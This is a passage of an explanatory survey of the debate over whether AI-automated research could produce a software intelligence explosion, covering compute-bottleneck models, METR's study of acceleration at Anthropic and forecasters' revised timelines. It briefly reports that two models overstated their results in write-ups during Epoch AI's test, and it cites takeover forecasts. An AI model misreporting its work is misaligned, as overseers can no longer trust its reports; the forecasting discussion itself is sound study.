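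AI researchers could also waste less computing time by thinking harder about which ideas to test, stopping unpromising runs early and fixing bugs. A washing-machine factory has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment. For these reasons Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He based this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Savings of this kind are also limited, because a laboratory that has stopped wasting half its computing time cannot make the same saving again.

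One of his arguments is weaker than it first appears. He credits Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, with the observation that enough AIs could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute entirely. But those AIs would themselves run on chips and would use far more computing power than the experiment they replaced.

Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, even allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. He argued that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference seems to matter sooner in the table, where 1,000 times the labour already gives a pace of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 32 at ρ = 0.

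### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results also hold for large models. Some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that measured this effect. The paper compared the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. In training runs of about 10^15 operations, the LSTM needed six times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same performance. At 10^17 operations it needed 28 times as much, and extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 transformer gives 91 times.

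A team from the University of Chicago's XLab concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A critic on LessWrong said this was false because researchers had first developed the three advances the team ranked largest at tiny scale. The critic accepted that the versions in modern models probably owed something to bigger experiments.

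The transformer partly supports the critic, because its sixfold advantage is easy to see in a small test, though the test would greatly understate the eventual gain. Chinchilla's recipe for balancing model size against training text is a harder case for the critic. By the 2025 paper's projection, it was no better than the earlier recipe at about 10^20 operations and at least ten times better at the scale of the largest models. A laboratory that tested both recipes only at the smaller scale would have had no reason to switch. Experimenters can look for a trend across several small sizes, as the critic suggested, but they must then assume that the trend continues at larger ones.

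Scale-dependence also makes past progress a poor guide to what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. The same paper estimated that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 when compute is allowed to grow as it did, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10^18 operations. With compute held constant, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of the gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Forethought notes that the evidence could also favor a software explosion. If larger computers make new kinds of improvement possible, an explosion that began with much more hardware than today's might produce many that nobody has yet been able to test.

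### Opposite answers from four laboratories

To find out how easily thought replaces compute in AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined what laboratories had actually bought. They began with a standard equation for the improvement of algorithms,

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ,

where A is the quality of the algorithms, R is the research effort from the production function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve (φ below one) or easier (φ above one). The exponent λ, which is at most one, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

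If σ is below one and chips are fixed, R cannot exceed its ceiling, so progress keeps accelerating only if φ is above one. But if φ were above one, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above one, the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to meet. If σ is exactly one, the condition is φ + (1−α)λ > 1. Whether sustained acceleration is possible therefore depends almost entirely on σ.

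They estimated σ from prices. The cost of compute fell steeply relative to researchers' pay, and a company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more of it per person. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The companies did buy much more compute per employee, which gave an estimate of σ = 2.58. That value would make compute and labour easy substitutes.

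Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments near the size of the latest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though computing got cheaper. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

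The second result depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data contain no case of a company running more or fewer of them. The first result uses better data but does not account for the growing size of useful experiments. The two estimates differ on which experiments count, as Davidson and the sceptics do, so they cannot settle that dispute.

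### Returns to software research

If compute and labour can replace each other well enough, the outcome depends on a second number, r, the returns to software research. It measures how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AIs do the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows down. In the notation above, r = λ/(1−φ).

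Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson did this for several areas of computing. In one example, image-recognition programs needed an eighteenth as much compute to run in 2017 as in 2012, so their efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compared such rates with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r was probably above one. They treated the shortage of compute for experiments as a separate obstacle and thought AI researchers could plausibly work around it.

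Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in two ways in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models were all above one, with wide margins of error. They then used OpenAI's growth after late 2022, when its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language-model training became about three times as efficient each year. With compute making up two-thirds of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96.

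Both methods cover a period when laboratories were adding compute as well as people, but in a software explosion only the labour would grow. Ho and Whitfill calculated the effect of this difference for σ = 1, where r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Because that share is about a third, all their estimates fell below one. The production function has no ceiling at σ = 1, so this version of the bottleneck argument does not depend on a hard limit to the pace of research.

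Davidson and Tom Houlden made a much smaller correction for fixed compute in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), although they also assumed σ = 1. They began with an r of 1.4 from computer vision, doubled it because better algorithms make AIs more capable as well as cheaper, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main stage of training. They then reduced it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because new scales of hardware would no longer bring easy gains, and to 1.2 because the best remaining ideas would be running out. Their range was 0.4 to 3.6. If they had divided by three for fixed compute, as Ho and Whitfill did, they would have ended near 0.5. They corrected less because the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown in the past either, and because improvements made after the main stage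 of training depend less on large experiments.

Their simulation begins when AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Based partly on surveys of AI researchers, they assumed that this would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They also assumed that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years did. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, half of which came from added compute, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

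The 60% figure depends more on the initial jump than on self-reinforcing growth. At the median values, each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the one before. An eightfold jump that lasted for a year would produce four years of progress without any further acceleration. The size of the jump depends on σ. If AI research had the same σ as American manufacturing, software progress could never exceed 5.7 times today's pace, and even the three-year result would be impossible.

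Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) accepted that scale-dependence inflates estimates of r. In its hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new algorithms at the 2025 scale, it would have found a gain of only 2.5 times.

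He thinks the distortion is small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, so compute grows little between an algorithm's discovery and its measurement. This would avoid most of the gap between 21,400 and 155, which built up over eight years of growing compute. But a small distortion can matter when r is close to one. In his example, the correction lowers the measured growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter, which would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. He has asked companies to publish the figures needed to measure the effect.

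In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objected to another assumption in these models, that enough copies of a weak researcher equal one excellent researcher. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above one for both.

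For capability, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimated from the spread of task lengths in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to humans. After he removed the part of the trend due to growing compute, the returns were 3.45, well above the threshold. Returns for efficiency were much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, because the work done per unit of compute grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

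Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it does not test the bottleneck argument. Adding that limit would presumably lower the 49% figure.

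The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also looked for diminishing returns in November 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they found AI progress had accelerated, but each further unit of progress required more research spending. Their model of self-improvement indicated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they take as evidence against an explosion. The optimistic models also assume that ideas get harder to find. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the difficulty rises steadily, yet progress still accelerates at first because the supply of AI researchers grows faster. Rising costs make an explosion less likely, but they rule it out only if difficulty rises quickly enough to bring r below one.

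## Who changed their view and who did not

In November 2026 several people who forecast AI progress moved their dates forward by years, while others kept theirs. Most of these revisions concern when a takeoff will begin. Fewer people have changed their minds about how long it will last or what will drive it, and some who seem to have changed their view have only reworded it.

In 2021, Paul Christiano's "slow takeoff" view already included an expectation of runaway progress once AI was speeding up AI research, which many people would now call an intelligence explosion. "Recursive self-improvement" once meant a program rewriting its own code, but now also covers a company whose models do most of its research. The milestones also vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that one forecaster may be dating the automation of AI research and another the moment when human decisions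 can no longer change the outcome.

### A sudden takeoff by other routes

Yudkowsky has not changed his conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They decline to predict when it will arrive. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected insight into the theory of AI to set off the takeoff, but the book describes modern AIs as grown, because a training process adjusts billions of numbers and nobody understands the resulting mind.

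Yudkowsky and Soares still think that dangerous minds could run on far less hardware. They propose international monitoring of anyone with more computing power than eight of the best GPUs of 2024, and a ban on publishing more efficient AI methods. Yudkowsky argued from physics for such minds in late 2021, in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023). He estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature, so an AI could in principle do much better. If he is right, today's data centres are a much larger hardware overhang than the one he described in 2008. The scaling laws can't show whether he is right, because they describe only the methods that people have tried.

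Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher, also expects a sudden takeoff, but argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it does not require recursive self-improvement. He thinks language models lack a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human brain has. The design of the brain fits into a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and computers without further changes to that design.

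Byrnes guesses that, once somebody finds the algorithm, a single gaming GPU could train a human-level mind and run it at human speed. It might then take zero to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the same step takes millions of person-years. A thousand copies working at human speed would do 30 person-years of work in 11 days, so there might be almost no time between the first warning and the end of the takeoff. In June 2025 he thought human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

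The main reply to Byrnes follows Christiano's 2021 reasoning that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it already, because it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes conceded that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he listed exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize.

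In 2026 one of OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a prize of the same size. This strengthens another objection that Byrnes had considered, that language models might discover the new algorithm themselves while automating AI research. He expected them to remain research tools, like existing software libraries, and added that his concern was the period after the discovery, whoever made it. The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 30 person-years, which depends on how much engineering an unknown design will need.

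### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Forethought and *AI 2027* kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but changed its mechanism. Both predict that many copies of a model will take over the research inside an AI company. Their best evidence in 2026 came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR researchers worked inside Anthropic, together putting in roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR measured capability with Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast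 as it had from March 2024 to that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating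 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR on the two findings that matter most for a takeoff.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress requires much more than twice the research labour. Progress comes from better software and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ is one, so the pace of software research rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold speedup in software therefore requires four to nine times the labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she puts the present figure at about ten times.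 Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Replacing each researcher with ten would achieve less, because the ten would have to coordinate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's study, used the same measure. Its author thought even a fourfold gain was very unlikely and would have radically shortened his timelines if he had believed in one.

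These figures are weaker evidence about the shortage of chips than they seem. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute for experiments would take about six times the labour at σ = 1, and about eleven times at the value for American manufacturing, which caps progress at about six times its original pace. Either number is plausible given what Anthropic's staff report, so the study is compatible with a bottleneck that becomes severe only later.

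The supply of experiment compute may also have grown. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says this growth probably helped drive the acceleration, since METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with that position.

### Forecasts after the study

*AI 2027* underwent the most detailed revision, which tracks two milestones. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task.

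In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of the second milestone before 2028 at 35–65%. They expect the same mechanism as in 2025, and their dates are roughly back to those of the original scenario.

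Kokotajlo and his colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is a reason to doubt the model and, to some extent, the measurement. The team also tried several simpler methods, which predicted that the superhuman researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the data comes from Anthropic.

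Forethought's position still depends on whether software progress can sustain itself. In 2025, Tom Davidson thought it probably could not. Lifland and colleagues report that if it can, a simple model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year.

Christiano's dates changed a lot. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. The mechanism is still the one Christiano described in 2021, but a takeover in 2027 would come without the years of rapid economic growth he then expected first. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are only now reacting to what the companies had been saying for months.

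### What the agents still cannot do

Sceptics also have new data. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

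Smith reports that the writer Theo Jaffee took these figures as a sign that AI cannot yet fully automate even small research tasks. That is true, but a large speed-up doesn't require full automation. An agent that succeeds half the time still saves a lot of work when a researcher can quickly recognise a failed attempt. The doubling in seven months also matters more for a forecast than the level in October.

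Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Its researchers asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent. The test covers only one method, but it is much closer to an automated researcher's work than a benchmark of coding tasks is. The results give some support to Byrnes's doubt that language models will find a new kind of AI on their own.

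METR reported a similar weakness two weeks after its Anthropic study, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The two results do not conflict, because the acceleration at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks. How much of AI research consists of such tasks remains uncertain.

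### Gradual or limited change

Hanson still objected to foom in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for *Quillette*. He argued that the scenario requires several unlikely things to happen together: one AI must find a way of improving itself that others lack, the method must keep working over an enormous range, and the AI's owners must fail to notice. The spread of similar models among several companies fits his view. A twofold acceleration at one company would count against it only if rivals could not copy the gains.

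Cannell argued in 2023 against the idea that a much more efficient mind remains to be found. He says Yudkowsky misapplied the physical limit on the energy used in computing, because a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch. He argues that evolution has already brought the brain close to the best that conventional hardware can do. He also thinks the basic learning algorithm is simple and already known, so intelligence depends mainly on the amount of training compute. If so, an AI that rewrote itself would find little to improve. He expected human-level AI to need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence to need far more.

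Cannell estimates that a brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations in 30 years of learning. The lower figure averages about 10^14 operations a second, which a good gaming GPU can match, so he may be closer to Byrnes on the hardware needed to run a mind than their conclusions suggest.

Readers of his post raised the more basic objection that even if nobody can beat the brain's efficiency, an AI could run on hardware the size of a factory. Jets may use more energy per mile than birds, but they are faster and carry passengers. According to one reader, Cannell had accepted that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level AI. His argument, if correct, would count against a superintelligence running in a basement, but it does little to rule out a rapid takeoff in large data centres.

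Ege Erdil has moved towards earlier dates while still thinking an explosion unlikely. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. They argued that horsepower alone did not transform the economy, because farming, transport, law, finance and cities had to change as well. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two dates may refer to different milestones, but 20% within about two years is a substantial risk for someone on the sceptical side to assign.

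Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects very fast progress without a runaway. In September, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop by which AI improves itself would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. That is far more pessimistic than the estimates of r, many of which are close to one. He argues that each gain in AI ability speeds up research by less than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. He also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's study weakened this last point six weeks later, although a single doubling of the pace is not a runaway. His other arguments allow for a temporary speedup, because a company can progress faster for a while by spending more.

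### Patel's change of mind

Patel, whose podcast has hosted much of this debate, changed his forecast more than almost anyone. In 2025 he told the Limitless Podcast that artificial general intelligence had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects them to equal the best experts in every field by 2030.

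Patel cited METR's study and the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But his main argument came from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI solved the problem without those abilities.

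Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, while mathematicians want understanding, and deep learning has advanced without much new theory. Persistent agents that know the whole literature could therefore make rapid progress by combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, which a friend at an AI company believes researchers could have invented two years earlier. Smith quotes him as saying that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed and that automated researchers would also work around the clock. Thinking speed is part of the argument again, but at a ratio far below the 20 million that Yudkowsky gave in 2008.

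The comparison with mathematics is weakest where experiments need a lot of time and computing power. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but testing a training method may take days on scarce chips, and a small test can give misleading results. Epoch AI gave the models it tested a measurable goal and a budget for experiments, but the models still fell well short of the human method.

Other critics questioned what would follow even if AI research were automated. Tadepalli argued that METR's study covers only AI research. Progress in other fields may require data that an AI cannot collect quickly, and the study gives people who expect that obstacle no reason to change their minds. One of Patel's readers, who uses AI at work every day, wrote that he saw nothing like the change Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that models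 still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, but he stood by his forecast.

| Who | Latest position | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Sudden takeoff, no date (2025) | Part of the mechanism: trained networks instead of theoretical insight |
| Byrnes | Sudden takeoff from a new algorithm (June 2025) | Mechanism, compared with the 2008 argument |
| Forethought | Explosion possible through automated research (2025–2026) | Mechanism, compared with the 2008 argument |
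| *AI 2027* authors | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (November 2026) | Date only |
| Christiano | AI takeover possible within 6–12 months (November 2026) | Date and wording |
| Hanson | Foom by a single AI very unlikely (2023) | Nothing substantial |
| Cannell | Little room for a more efficient mind (2023) | Nothing substantial |
| Erdil | 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 (November 2026) | Date, perhaps partly the milestone |
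| Naam | Self-improvement loop far too weak (September 2026) | No earlier forecast to compare |
| Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) | Date and expected speed |
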